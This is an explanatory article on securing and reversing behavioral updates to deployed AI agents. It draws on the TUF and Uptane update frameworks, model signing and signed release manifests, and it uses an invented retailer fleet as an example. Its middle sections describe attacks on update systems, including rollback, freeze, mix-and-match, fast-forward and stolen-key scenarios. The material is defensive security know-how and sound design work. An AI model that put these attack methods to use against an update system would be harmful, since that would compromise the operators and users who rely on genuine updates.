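# Safely rolling out and rolling back behavioral updates to deployed AI agents

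## What an update to deployed AI agents changes

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, calling tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment form. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and do office work, and often change how these agents work. A *behavioral update* is any change by an operator that alters what a deployed agent does, whether or not the model changes. The operator is whoever can make such a change, and a *fleet* is all the running agents that one operator can update.

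Operators update agents to fix faults, add abilities and cut costs. An update can also make some behavior worse, which engineers call a *regression*. Since the agents in a fleet usually run the same software, a regression can reach all of them within hours.

### The parts of an agent

The model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that training produces, and they determine what text the model produces for a given input. Only the company that trained the model can change them, unless the weights are public, in which case anyone can retrain a copy. Training is slow, but a company can move users onto new weights quickly. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT's users over two days in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

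The *system prompt* is the standing instruction that the operator places before every conversation. It is plain text, so anyone with access to the configuration can edit it, and the new wording applies from the next request. To correct that GPT-4o update, OpenAI deployed an edit to the system prompt late on a Sunday night, then restored the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours.

*Tool definitions* give the name, purpose and inputs of each tool. The model uses these descriptions to choose tools, so rewording one can change which tool the agent uses. The agent's developer writes the definitions, and they can change during a job. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), since October 30, 2026, developers using its Agents API, a service for running agents, have been able to replace a running session's tool list. Changes to tools the developer supplies take effect at the next call to the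 model.

The *harness* is the program around the model that feeds it context, runs its tools and keeps its history. Harnesses change fast. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the releases of five open-source harnesses for coding agents up to February 2026. The slowest averaged 1.5 releases a week and the fastest 18, compared with 0.8 for VS Code, Microsoft's widely used code editor.

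*Settings* include the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers, and the temperature, which controls how random its choice of each word is. The operator sets the defaults, and users can sometimes override them. Changing a default means editing one value in a file, and the change can take effect immediately. The model's provider can also remove a setting. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not accept a custom temperature.

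*Memory* is whatever the agent keeps from earlier work or looks up in stored documents. It changes with use, even when no one releases an update, so two agents running identical software can behave differently. OpenAI found that in some cases a user's stored memories made a model's flattery worse. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design. The agent carries nothing from one session to the next, and longer-lived knowledge enters only as numbered versions that engineers have evaluated and can withdraw.

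*Routing* selects the server that handles a request, and *serving software* runs the weights on the chips. Both belong to the company that hosts the model, and a change takes effect as soon as a request reaches an altered server. Users cannot see either, so faults in them look just like a worse model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes one such episode. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour of August 31, 2025, a misconfigured server corrupted some outputs, and a compiler fault degraded a smaller model for almost two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), one of the bugs lasted from August 5 to September 4.

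An *agent release* is one exact combination of weights, system prompt, tool definitions, harness, settings and serving software, shipped as a unit. It excludes memory, which stays in place when the release changes, and routing, which can determine which release a request reaches. Many companies still ship the parts separately. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints about its coding agent in 2026 to a reasoning default, a context-handling bug and a line in the system prompt, which the company had shipped on three different dates.

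### Who holds which part

A developer that hosts its own agent, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, controls nearly everything about it. An update reaches users at their next request, and they have no copy of the old version to return to.

When users install an agent on their own machines, the harness runs there, while the weights usually stay on a provider's servers and can change independently. According to Anthropic's setup guide for Claude Code, the standard installation downloads new versions in the background and switches to them at the next start. Users receive every release immediately by default, or they can choose a "stable" channel that runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions. A week's delay can span several releases, since Anthropic took the program from version 2.1.143 to 2.1.149 between May 18 and May 22, 2026. OpenClaw, another locally installed agent, ships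 with automatic updates off. Once a user turns them on, the updater waits for running work to finish and then counts down one minute, but after 15 minutes it goes ahead even if work remains. Because these settings and timings differ between users, many versions of an agent are in use at any moment.

A business that builds an agent on another company's model has the least control over the model itself. For example, Wang and colleagues report that LinkedIn's support agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through Microsoft's Azure cloud. LinkedIn's engineers change prompts and retrieval through configuration, roughly once a week, without redeploying the program, but the provider controls the weights and the serving software.

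Such a business can protect itself in part by *pinning*, which means fixing an agent to one named version so that it does not update by itself. In a 2023 passage that a user quoted in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, OpenAI explained that a dated model name stays fixed, while the generic name "points to the latest model version". The company offered the fixed names because a new version can do worse on some tasks. OpenAI changed the model behind the generic name "chat-latest" in August, October and November 2026. Such changes can have a large effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 in long conversations through one such name and repeated the test two months later. Between the two tests, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior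 flipped.

Pinning a model by name does not freeze the software that serves it. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna handled images. Both names stayed the same, and the company advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A similar change could also introduce a fault without a change of name.

| Part | Developer hosts the agent | User installs the agent | Business builds on a provider's model |
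|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Model provider, on its servers | Provider; the business picks the model name |
| System prompt | Developer | Developer; the user can often add to it | Business |
| Tool definitions | Developer | Developer and user | Business |
| Harness | Developer | Developer publishes it, the user's machine installs it | Business, unless it rents the provider's |
| Settings | Developer, with some choices for users | Developer sets defaults, the user can override many | Business, within the provider's limits |
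| Memory | Developer stores it, use changes it | Mostly files on the user's machine | Business |
| Routing and serving software | Developer | Model provider | Provider |

### Hashes, signatures and keys

A machine that receives an update needs to check whether it came from the right people. The basic tool is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, reduces any file to 256 bits, from one line of a prompt to hundreds of gigabytes of weights. If a single character changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

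A *digital signature* ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a secret *private key* and a *public key* that anyone may have. The signer's computer combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the matching private key and that the file has not changed since it was signed.

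With each release of Claude Code, Anthropic publishes a signed list of SHA-256 hashes, one for each version of the program (Windows, macOS and so on). A user who checks the signature and then compares their program's hash with the one listed knows that the program is Anthropic's. This check covers only the program on the user's machine, not the model weights or serving software on the servers it connects to.

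An *online key* is a private key kept on a machine with a network connection. Software can use it to sign new files at any hour without a person present, but so can an intruder who takes over the machine. An *offline key* is kept on a device with no connection, perhaps in a safe, and someone has to fetch it for each signature. This makes the key much harder to steal but also much slower to use, which is a problem when an operator needs to send out a repair on a Sunday night.

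### Forged updates and faulty ones

An outsider may forge an update, alter it in transit, or pass off an old version with known security holes as the current one. Hashes, signatures and careful handling of keys are meant to prevent this.

An update can also make agents behave badly even when it is genuine, meaning the operator's own staff wrote, approved and released it. The GPT-4o update, the Claude Code changes and Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025 were all cases of this. A signature check would have caught none of them, because it only verifies who released a file, not what the file does.

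Genuine updates to ordinary software can be faulty too, but several properties of language models make the faults harder to catch. Most programs give the same output for the same input, so a failed test points to a fault. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and even with the randomness turned down, small differences in how the chips group their arithmetic can change the result. OpenAI warns developers in *Backward compatibility*, part of its API reference, that model outputs are "by their nature variable". Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this variation when they compared 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports their finding that a repeated question got a different answer from the same version 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

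This variation makes single observations hard to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4's code for a database function passed all their tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected an unannounced change in the provider's systems. That may be right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, and ordinary variation would explain the failure about as well.

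Developers also have no complete specification to test an update against. The maker of a conventional software component documents what it should do, and any departure from that is a bug. Chishti and colleagues point out that the provider of a hosted model supplies nothing equivalent, and they propose that each business write its own rules, for instance that every output in a given format must be valid. Such rules help, but they cover only what somebody thought of beforehand. OpenAI does publish a long description of how its models should behave, the Model Spec, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes it as a "living document", and the company revised it again in August 2026. Ordinary software tests do not make up for the missing specification. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced several drops in the quality of one coding agent, Qwen Code, to particular changes in its harness, all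 of which had passed the project's automated checks.

Finally, a small edit can have wide effects. The harness typically sends the system prompt and the conversation so far to the model at every step, so one added sentence can affect every decision the agent makes. The line in Claude Code's system prompt limited the length of answers, and Anthropic later measured a 3% drop on one evaluation.

How much harness changes matter is less settled. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept the weights fixed and changed how the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. The number of programming tasks the agent solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. But Lewis deliberately gave the model very little room for context, which is where such handling matters most. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model and found no significant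 improvement in the share of bugs it fixed, while later releases used nearly twice as much text per task. With 50 tasks and two runs each, they could have missed a change of a few points. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tried seven models in three harnesses and found that swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. The exceptions depended on the model. One harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than another with one model and 14 points higher with a different model. Most harness changes therefore probably have little effect on success rates, but a few have a large effect. An operator cannot tell which changes will matter from the size of the edit or from how the same edit worked with a different model.

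### An invented fleet

In this invented example, a retailer runs 10,000 customer-support agents that each handle 50 tasks a day, or 500,000 in total. The agents answer questions, look up orders and issue refunds. The retailer wants to move them from release 41 to release 42, which has new weights and one new line in the system prompt: "Resolve the customer's problem in as few messages as possible." Everything else stays the same.

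Suppose release 42 mishandles one task in every thousand that release 41 would have got right, which affects 500 customers a day. If the agents varied as much as the steadier of the two 2023 models, running one day's tasks twice on release 41 would give different results for about 14,000 of them, so the 500 new errors would be hard to find. Even if the retailer found them, it would not know whether the cause was the new weights, the new line, or a harmful effect that the line has only in combination with the new weights. To separate these, the retailer would have to test the old weights with the new line and the new weights without it, two combinations it has never released and does not plan to release.

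## How package and car update systems withstand stolen keys

Files signed with a stolen private key pass the same signature check as the operator's own files. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two break-ins from around August 2008 that exposed this weakness. In the first, an intruder got into the server where the Fedora project signed packages for its Linux operating system. Staff typed the signing key's passphrase on that machine, so the intruder may have captured it. Fedora then sent users a new key in a package signed with the old key, but anyone who had the old key could have done the same. In the second, an intruder got the signing system at Red Hat, another Linux publisher, to sign malicious copies of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. Red Hat believed the key was safe because special hardware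 held it, but the malicious copies had valid signatures, and the company had no secure way to make its users' machines reject them.

Samuel and colleagues concluded that engineers should expect to lose some keys and limit the damage each loss can do. Their design, The Update Framework (TUF), grew out of the updater for Tor, an anonymity network. TUF governs the exchange between a *repository*, which stores the software, and a *client*, the program on each user's machine that checks for and downloads updates.

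### Attacks on an update system

Samuel and colleagues assume an attacker who holds at least one signing key and can answer the client's requests, for instance by impersonating the repository. The attacker wins if the client installs, or keeps, anything other than the newest genuine software. The Update Framework's *Security* page lists ten kinds of attack, of which these are the most relevant to agents:

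- **Arbitrary installation.** The attacker gets the client to install any file the attacker likes.
- **Rollback attack.** The attacker offers a genuine but old version and later exploits its known security holes. Operators also use the word "rollback" for deliberately returning a fleet to an earlier release, which is not an attack.
- **Freeze attack.** The attacker keeps sending the client files it already has, so that no sign of a newer version reaches it.
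- **Mix-and-match attack.** The attacker combines files that were never in the repository at the same time, such as a new program and an outdated library. With an agent, the result might be a new system prompt alongside old tool definitions.
- **Fast-forward attack.** The attacker raises the version numbers in the repository's records far above their true values. Clients then mistake every later genuine update for an old one and reject it.

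Only arbitrary installation requires malicious software. In the other four attacks, every program that the client installs or keeps can be genuine, so signing each program would not prevent them. No design can guarantee that an update arrives, since an attacker who controls the connection can always block it. TUF is meant to ensure that, while updates are blocked, the client doesn't install the wrong software and detects the interference.

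### Four roles and their keys

TUF places signed records, called *metadata*, alongside the software. A *role* is a set of keys with permission to sign one kind of record. Clients accept a record only if at least *t* of the role's *n* keys have signed it, where *t* is the role's threshold. With a threshold of three out of four, a thief who steals two keys cannot forge a record that clients will accept, and staff who lose one key can still sign valid records.

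The *root* role signs the list of keys and thresholds for all the roles, including its own. Every client ships with a copy of this list, and all later trust depends on it. Staff should keep the root keys offline and use them less than any others.

The *targets* role signs a list of the genuine files, with the size and hash of each, but not the files themselves. The format does not depend on what the files contain, so a target file could be a system prompt or a program.

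The *snapshot* role signs a list of the current version number of each targets record, so a client that follows the list cannot end up with a mix of records from different dates.

The *timestamp* role signs a very short record that gives the hash and version number of the newest snapshot record. An automated process signs a new copy at frequent intervals, so this key has to be online. Each copy soon expires, so an attacker cannot replay an old one for long. According to the specification, staff should keep the keys of the other three roles offline. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp and snapshot records are separate because clients download the timestamp record constantly, so it should be small, and because the snapshot keys can stay offline only if the frequent signing uses a different key.

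The targets role can also delegate, or authorize another set of keys to sign for some of the files. In a prototype for PyPI, the public repository of Python libraries, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role. A thief who stole one developer's key could then endanger only the users of that developer's libraries. The drawback was a snapshot record of about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed, which changed whenever any developer published a new version.

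Every record has an expiry date, after which clients reject it, so they automatically stop trusting a key that nobody renews. Staff can also revoke a key at once by signing a new root record that omits it. Replacing root keys takes more care. Fedora made the mistake of relying on a possibly stolen key to authenticate its replacement. In TUF, the new root record must meet the signature thresholds of both the old and the new root keys. For example, if the old record requires two signatures and the new one three, the new record needs two from the old keys and three from the new. A thief with one old root key therefore cannot introduce a replacement. If a thief has enough root keys to meet the threshold, though, TUF offers no secure recovery. The operator has to replace the keys through some other channel and should assume that the affected machines are infected.

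Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do after stealing enough keys to meet the threshold of one or more roles:

| Roles whose keys the attacker holds | Install malicious software | Freeze clients | Mix files from different dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, targets, or both | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, with or without targets | No | Until another role's record expires | No |
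| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root record expires | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root record expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This protection is weaker if the operator keeps the snapshot key online for convenience. An intruder on the server then gets both the timestamp and snapshot keys, and only the offline targets keys still protect users' machines.

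### What a client checks, in order

Suppose that the retailer with 10,000 support agents distributes its releases through TUF, with each release as one target file. A machine that runs release 41 has stored version 3 of the root record, version 900 of the timestamp record, version 60 of the snapshot record and version 41 of the targets record. When the retailer publishes release 42, it raises the last three numbers by one. The client on that machine then works through these steps:

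1. **Time.** The client notes the time and uses it for every expiry check, so that no record can expire halfway through the update.
2. **Root.** The client asks for version 4 of the root record. If one exists, it must have exactly that number and enough signatures from both the old and the new keys. The client then asks for version 5, and so on until it finds no newer record. It checks that the last one has not expired. If the timestamp or snapshot keys have changed, it deletes its stored copies of those two records.
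3. **Timestamp.** The client checks the signatures against the keys in the root record. It compares the version number, 901, with the stored 900. An equal number would mean that there was nothing new, and a lower one would point to a rollback attack. The snapshot version that the record lists must not be lower than 60, and the record must not have expired, since an expired record could mean a freeze attack.
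4. **Snapshot.** The hash and version number must match those in the timestamp record. The client checks the signatures and the expiry date. It also checks that no targets record has a lower version number than before or has disappeared from the list.
5. **Targets.** The version number must match the snapshot record, and the client again checks signatures and expiry. It then looks for release 42 in this record and, if it is not there, searches the delegated records in order of priority.
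6. **The file.** The client downloads no more than the listed number of bytes and compares the file's hash with the listed one. If they match, it hands release 42 to the program that will install it.

The deletion in step 2 lets clients recover from a fast-forward attack. A thief with the timestamp key could publish a record numbered two billion, and clients would reject the retailer's genuine record, number 902. Once the retailer replaces the stolen key through the root role, clients discard the inflated number and accept 902.

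When a check fails, the client stops the update, reports the reason and can try again later. TUF does not specify what should happen to the software already running, so the retailer would have to decide whether an agent that cannot obtain fresh records should keep serving customers on release 41 or stop.

### Why cars needed more

A modern car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), which operate parts such as the engine, brakes and door locks. Various suppliers write their software, and the manufacturer may never see the source code. Some ECUs have no reliable clock, some can store only one copy of their software, and most reach the internet only through another ECU. In *Uptane* (2016), Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues examined what would happen if a manufacturer applied TUF to a car unchanged. They found that an attacker could make the car fail without stealing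 any keys, by tampering with messages on its internal network. Their design, also called Uptane, keeps TUF's roles and adds protections against such attacks.

The largest addition resolves a conflict over keys. A manufacturer wants to choose the software for each car individually, because some owners have paid for extra features, and to withdraw a faulty version at once. Both require online keys, which are the easiest to steal. The 2016 design therefore added a separate role, the director, for choosing versions. The current Uptane standard turns it into a second repository, so that there are now two, each with its own four roles:

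- The *Image repository* establishes which software is genuine. People manage it, using offline keys for its targets records, and it gives the same records to every car. Uptane's deployment advice assumes that its contents change only every two weeks or every month.
- The *Director repository* tells each car which of those genuine versions to install. It is an automated service with online keys. When a car asks for updates, the Director looks up its ECUs in a database, works out which versions are compatible, and signs a fresh list that assigns one file and hash to each ECU.

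An ECU that performs *full verification* checks the records of both repositories and installs a file only if its hash matches in both. To install malicious software on it, an attacker must therefore compromise both the Director's online keys and the Image repository's offline keys.

Uptane's advice includes example thresholds. At least five of eight administrators should have to sign a root record, and the Image repository's main targets record could require three of four keys. The Director's other roles can have a single key each, because an intruder on their online server could use any extra keys kept there too. Root records can last a year, while the Director's other records should expire after about a day.

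Weak ECUs cannot do all these checks, so the standard also allows *partial verification*. One ECU in the car, the *primary*, downloads everything, performs full verification and distributes the files. The others, the *secondaries*, can either do full verification or check only the Director's targets record. Partial verification requires little computation, but an ECU that uses it has no independent evidence that its software is genuine. It also does not process root records, so it has no secure way to replace a stolen key over the air.

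Four further additions deal with attacks inside the car:

- **The vehicle version manifest.** After installing an update, each ECU signs a report that gives the hash of its software. The primary gathers the reports into a manifest and sends it with its next request to the Director. If an attacker, or a flat battery, has stopped some of the ECUs from updating, the Director can detect the mismatch.
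- **A trusted source of time.** Expiry dates cannot stop a freeze attack on an ECU that has no reliable clock. In the 2016 design, each ECU sends a random number to a time server, which signs that number together with the current time. An attacker cannot reuse an old answer, because the next request contains a different number. The current standard allows other methods, though Uptane's advice rules out ordinary GPS signals, which are easy to fake.
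- **Spare storage.** An attacker on the internal network can send an ECU random data instead of software. An ECU with room for only one copy overwrites its working software before it can check the data, and then cannot start. With room for a second copy, or at least for the parts that changed, the ECU rejects the bad data and starts the last working version.
- **Broadcast records.** The primary sends the same records to all secondaries at once, which makes it harder for an attacker to give different instructions to different ECUs.

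### Three thefts

All these cases come from an analysis by Kuppusamy and colleagues. They assume that the attacker can also intercept and alter messages to the car.

A thief who steals only the Director's keys can sign instructions for any car, but a fully verifying ECU still compares each hash with the Image repository's records, so the thief can choose only among genuine files. The thief can still make parts of the car fail by ordering versions that do not work together. The thief could presumably also sign empty lists, which would keep cars on their present software. Sending cars back to an older version is harder, because by default ECUs reject software with a lower version number. The manufacturer also loses its check for incomplete installations, because the Director examines the manifests.

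To recover, the manufacturer uses the offline root keys to replace the Director's keys. Fully verifying ECUs can receive the change over the air. Uptane still recommends calling the cars in to a dealership, both for a safety inspection and because the partially verifying ECUs need new software before they will reject the old key.

A thief who has the Director's keys and controls a car's primary can install anything on the car's partially verifying ECUs, including old versions with known security holes. These ECUs can check only the Director's signature, which the thief can forge, and normally rely on the primary for the other checks. Fully verifying secondaries do every check themselves, so they still accept only genuine files. Kuppusamy and colleagues therefore recommend full verification for every ECU on which safety depends. The thief must also break into each car's primary, whereas the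 stolen Director keys work against all of the manufacturer's cars.

A thief who holds a supplier's signing key and the online keys (the Director's keys and the Image repository's snapshot and timestamp keys) can sign a malicious file in the supplier's name, publish it in the Image repository and order cars to install it. Full verification does not stop this attack because both repositories agree, and the thief does not need to control anything inside the car. But the supplier's key is valid only for that supplier's ECUs, so the thief can still install only genuine files on all others.

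A thief could do little with the supplier's key alone, because they could not publish the file or order its installation. That key may also be the easiest offline key to steal. Under Uptane's advice, a supplier can require just one signature out of two keys so that it can keep working if it loses one, although the advice recommends a higher threshold where many ECUs are at risk. The manufacturer can make this theft harder by keeping the Image repository's snapshot and timestamp keys offline too, but then people have to renew those records by hand, and the advice favors online keys for most manufacturers. The standard does not promise protection in this case, because it assumes that an attacker may take over either repository but not both.

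### The formal verification of Uptane

At first, these conclusions rested on the designers' own reasoning. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024) then applied formal verification to version 2.1 of the design in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, presented at the RAID security conference. Formal verification means describing a design mathematically and having a computer either prove that it has a given property or find a sequence of events that violates that property.

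The researchers used Tamarin, a program that analyzes cryptographic protocols, to determine whether an attacker could forge each message, only replay an old copy, or do neither. They then gave the attacker exactly those abilities in a second model and used another program, Kind 2, to search it for violations of eight properties. They tested each property in nine situations, ranging from no attacker to one with the keys of both repositories, for a total of 72 cases. Manufacturers may also leave out some of Uptane's features. Testing every combination of four such features separately would have taken 1,152 runs, but Kind 2 can identify which missing features cause a violation, so one run per case was enough.

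The modeled car had one primary and two secondaries, and the analysis focused on secondaries that perform only partial verification. Kind 2 settled 69 of the 72 cases and timed out on the other three. The table gives the results for five of the situations, with all four optional features included.

| Property | No attacker | Attacker outside the car | Attacker outside and inside | Outside and inside, with the Director's keys | Outside, with the primary's reporting key |
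|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECUs accept only the newest instructions | Held | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| The Director accepts only the newest manifest | Held | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| ECUs never go back to an older version | Held | Held | Undecided | Broken | Held |
| ECUs never accept an attacker's software | Held | Held | Held | Broken | Held |
| The Director never accepts a forged report | Held | Held | Held | Held | Broken |
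| ECUs never accept instructions for incompatible files | Held | Held | Held | Broken | Held |
| The installed files are always compatible | Held | Held | Broken | Broken | Held |
| ECUs never accept files for the wrong hardware | Held | Held | Undecided | Broken | Undecided |

Adding the Image repository's keys to the stolen Director keys did not change any result, which makes sense because these secondaries never check the Image repository.

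The table's most important result is that an attacker without stolen keys could not install malicious software, even from inside the car. Most of the damage came once the attacker also had the Director's keys, and in that case the analysis was less reassuring than the one from 2016. Lorch and colleagues showed that such an attacker can bypass the primary's checks without taking over the primary, by sending messages over the internal network straight to the secondaries. Car thieves already use this technique to unlock and start cars. Uptane's advice for version 2.1 contains the same warning about partial verification.

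The analysis found eleven attacks, five of them already known. Lorch and colleagues count the other six as new, although three of these were familiar attacks that needed fewer stolen keys than earlier work had assumed.

The freeze attack, one of those three, requires no stolen keys. The attacker blocks the messages that carry the current time and keeps resending old instructions. The standard did not make clear what an ECU should do without a valid time message, and two passages of the deployment advice conflicted. If the ECU keeps using the last time it received, the old instructions never expire. A trusted clock therefore protects an ECU only if the ECU stops updating when it cannot reach the clock.

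Two new attacks delay the manifest or one of the reports in it. Each report contains a number that may be used only once, so the Director can reject copies. But an attacker can intercept a manifest before it arrives and deliver it later. Because the Director has not received its number before, it accepts the manifest as current and may then choose the wrong updates for the car. The attacker can do the same inside the car with a single ECU's report, which the primary then includes in an otherwise fresh manifest. A manifest adapted for agents would have the same problem, since a valid signature on a report shows which machine made it but not when.

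The last new attack was a rollback attack. If a manufacturer neither increases a targets record's version number with each change nor includes version numbers for the software itself, an attacker without any keys can replay an old record and its old software. A manufacturer might have a sensible reason for each omission, such as letting an ECU switch freely between two equivalent versions.

The standard's maintainers confirmed the findings. By the time the paper was published, they had addressed both manifest attacks and were working on the freeze attack.

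The proofs cover only part of the design. The researchers left out delegation, so they did not test the theft of a supplier's key. They also did not examine secondaries that perform full verification, the configuration Uptane recommends, and they had no complete, freely available implementation to test. The attacks are good evidence of flaws in the written standard, but the proofs do not show that any particular car is safe.

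### What both designs leave out

In the 2016 paper, Kuppusamy and colleagues exclude four kinds of attack, including physical tampering and attacks that exploit programming errors in an ECU's software. They also exclude any compromise of the systems in which a manufacturer or supplier builds, stores and packages its software. An intruder in those systems can insert malicious code that honest staff then sign with genuine keys. Samuel and colleagues also excluded such intrusions for TUF in 2010, and the current Uptane standard explicitly excludes malware inside a trusted package. When Lorch and colleagues added such an intruder to their model as a check, seven of the eight properties failed.

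Fourth, Kuppusamy and colleagues exclude random failures because they consider the car industry already good at handling them, so their paper deals only with intelligent attackers. Operators of AI agents cannot assume that random failures are already handled well, because faults in agents are harder to catch than faults in ordinary software.

Neither TUF nor Uptane checks whether genuine software behaves well, so the retailer's release 42, once properly signed, would pass every check in both designs despite its errors. After someone noticed the errors, Uptane's manifest would show which machines had release 42, and the Director could stop sending it to others within minutes. But the spare copy of release 41 would not start by itself, because an ECU returns to its previous software only when the new file fails a check. The protection against rollback attacks could also prevent a return to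 release 41, because a machine that rejects lower version numbers will reject it unless the retailer has prepared an authorized exception.

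## Authorizing and signing a complete agent release

TUF can protect any file, so an operator who adopts it still has to decide what that file should contain. An agent's weights, system prompt and tool definitions often come from different teams and are stored in different systems. If each team signs only its own part, an agent can still be assembled from validly signed parts that were never tested together. The operator also has to decide who must approve a release and which program blocks unapproved releases from running.

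A signature reveals only changes made between signing and checking. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could tamper with it between training and publication. Users should ideally check the signature just before loading the model into memory. For an agent, the check belongs in the *host*, the software that loads the agent's parts and starts it. Asking the agent which version it is proves nothing, because the model could generate a wrong answer.

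### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A large model is usually a folder containing several files of weights, plus files for the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older signing methods work poorly for such a folder. If the publisher signs each file separately, a user can combine signed files that do not belong together. If the publisher signs everything as one package, they have to sign and distribute the whole package again after a small configuration change, and a user who needs one part has to download and check all of it.

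The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry group, released a format in June 2025 that avoids both problems. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe one signed list that covers every file. CoSAI gives the steps:

1. The signer's program computes a hash of each file. It can hash several files at once, and it can split extremely large files and hash the portions.
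2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list with a fixed layout, so that the same files always produce the same list. It can also compute a *root hash*, a single hash that stands for the whole model in other documents.
3. It signs the list and saves the list and signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. The user's program checks the signature, hashes the files on disk again and accepts the model only if every hash matches.

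Red Hat's example uses one of IBM's Granite models. After signing, the user deletes one configuration file, and the check fails.

The signer can use an ordinary private key or Sigstore, a signing service that replaces long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer proves their identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. This leaves no permanent key to steal, although someone who takes over the account could still sign. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, so a rogue insider cannot secretly release a model in the company's name, provided the company monitors the log, as Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* advises.

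Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalog. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company signs each model just before publication, so the signature cannot reveal earlier tampering. IBM signs its Granite models with the same tool. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model with the uploader's identity during upload to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data. NVIDIA has also extended the signing format to agent *skills*, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a particular task. The strict form of the signature check fails if anyone adds a file to a signed skill. NVIDIA scans and reviews each skill before signing it because signing "does not prove a skill is safe", according to its *Verify Signed Agent Skills*.

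OMS's list covers only one folder, but an agent's prompt and tools may be stored elsewhere. CoSAI expects the same approach to work for agents once suitable software exists. An old model with a valid signature also passes the check, so clients still need TUF's version numbers and expiry dates to detect a rollback or freeze attack. People who use a hosted model never receive the files, so they can't check the signature themselves. In a March 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif noted that no system in production signs individual outputs to show which model version produced them.

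### A manifest for release 42

A *release manifest* is a signed list of every component of an agent release, each identified by its hash. Suppose that the retailer with 10,000 support agents runs a model with public weights on its own servers, so that it holds all the files. Its manifest for release 42 might contain the following, with invented hashes shortened to eight characters:

| Component | Contents | SHA-256 hash | Same as in release 41? |
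|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retrained support model (root hash of all its files) | 9c41e07a | No |
| System prompt | Support instructions, with the new line about few messages | 27bd5f10 | No |
| Tools | Definitions and code for order lookup, search and refunds | e3086ac9 | Yes |
| Harness | Program that runs the agent | 51fa92d4 | Yes |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, temperature, length limit | b80c3e67 | Yes |
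| Serving software | Program that runs the weights on the chips | 0d75a1f2 | Yes |

Two of the six components, the weights and the prompt, have changed. If the retailer signed each component separately, a host could combine the old and new versions in four ways, and all four would pass signature verification even though the retailer has approved only two.

Suppose a host downloads the new prompt, but its connection fails before the new weights arrive. Before restarting the agent, the host hashes each part it is about to load. The prompt matches only the manifest for release 42, and the weights match only the one for release 41. Since neither manifest matches all six parts, the host refuses to start the agent. If it has kept the old prompt, it can run release 41 until the download succeeds.

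Two proposals deal with what such a list should cover. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an "Agent Bill of Materials", which includes the model, the system prompt and the tools. It hashes the prompt when the agent loads it, which would reveal any text that other software had added to the prompt after approval. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) ties an agent's access rights to a certificate that names its model and lists its skills. The host keeps hashing the skills while the agent runs and cuts off access if they no longer match the certificate. Memories and user preferences do not affect that hash, so the agent can update them without losing access. The retailer would similarly have to hash the fixed part of the prompt separately from details that change with every conversation, such as the customer's name.

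If the retailer rented a hosted model instead, it could not hash the weights or the serving software. For this case, the Agent Bill of Materials uses a certificate from the provider that links the model's name to a particular version of the service. Without one, the retailer could only list the name of its pinned version and trust the provider.

After loading a release, each of the retailer's hosts could sign an *installed-version report*, which lists the hashes of the components the host has loaded. The report is modeled on Uptane's vehicle version manifest, and an attacker could delay either one. To prevent this, the retailer's server could send a fresh random number with each request, require the host to include it in the report, and reject late reports.

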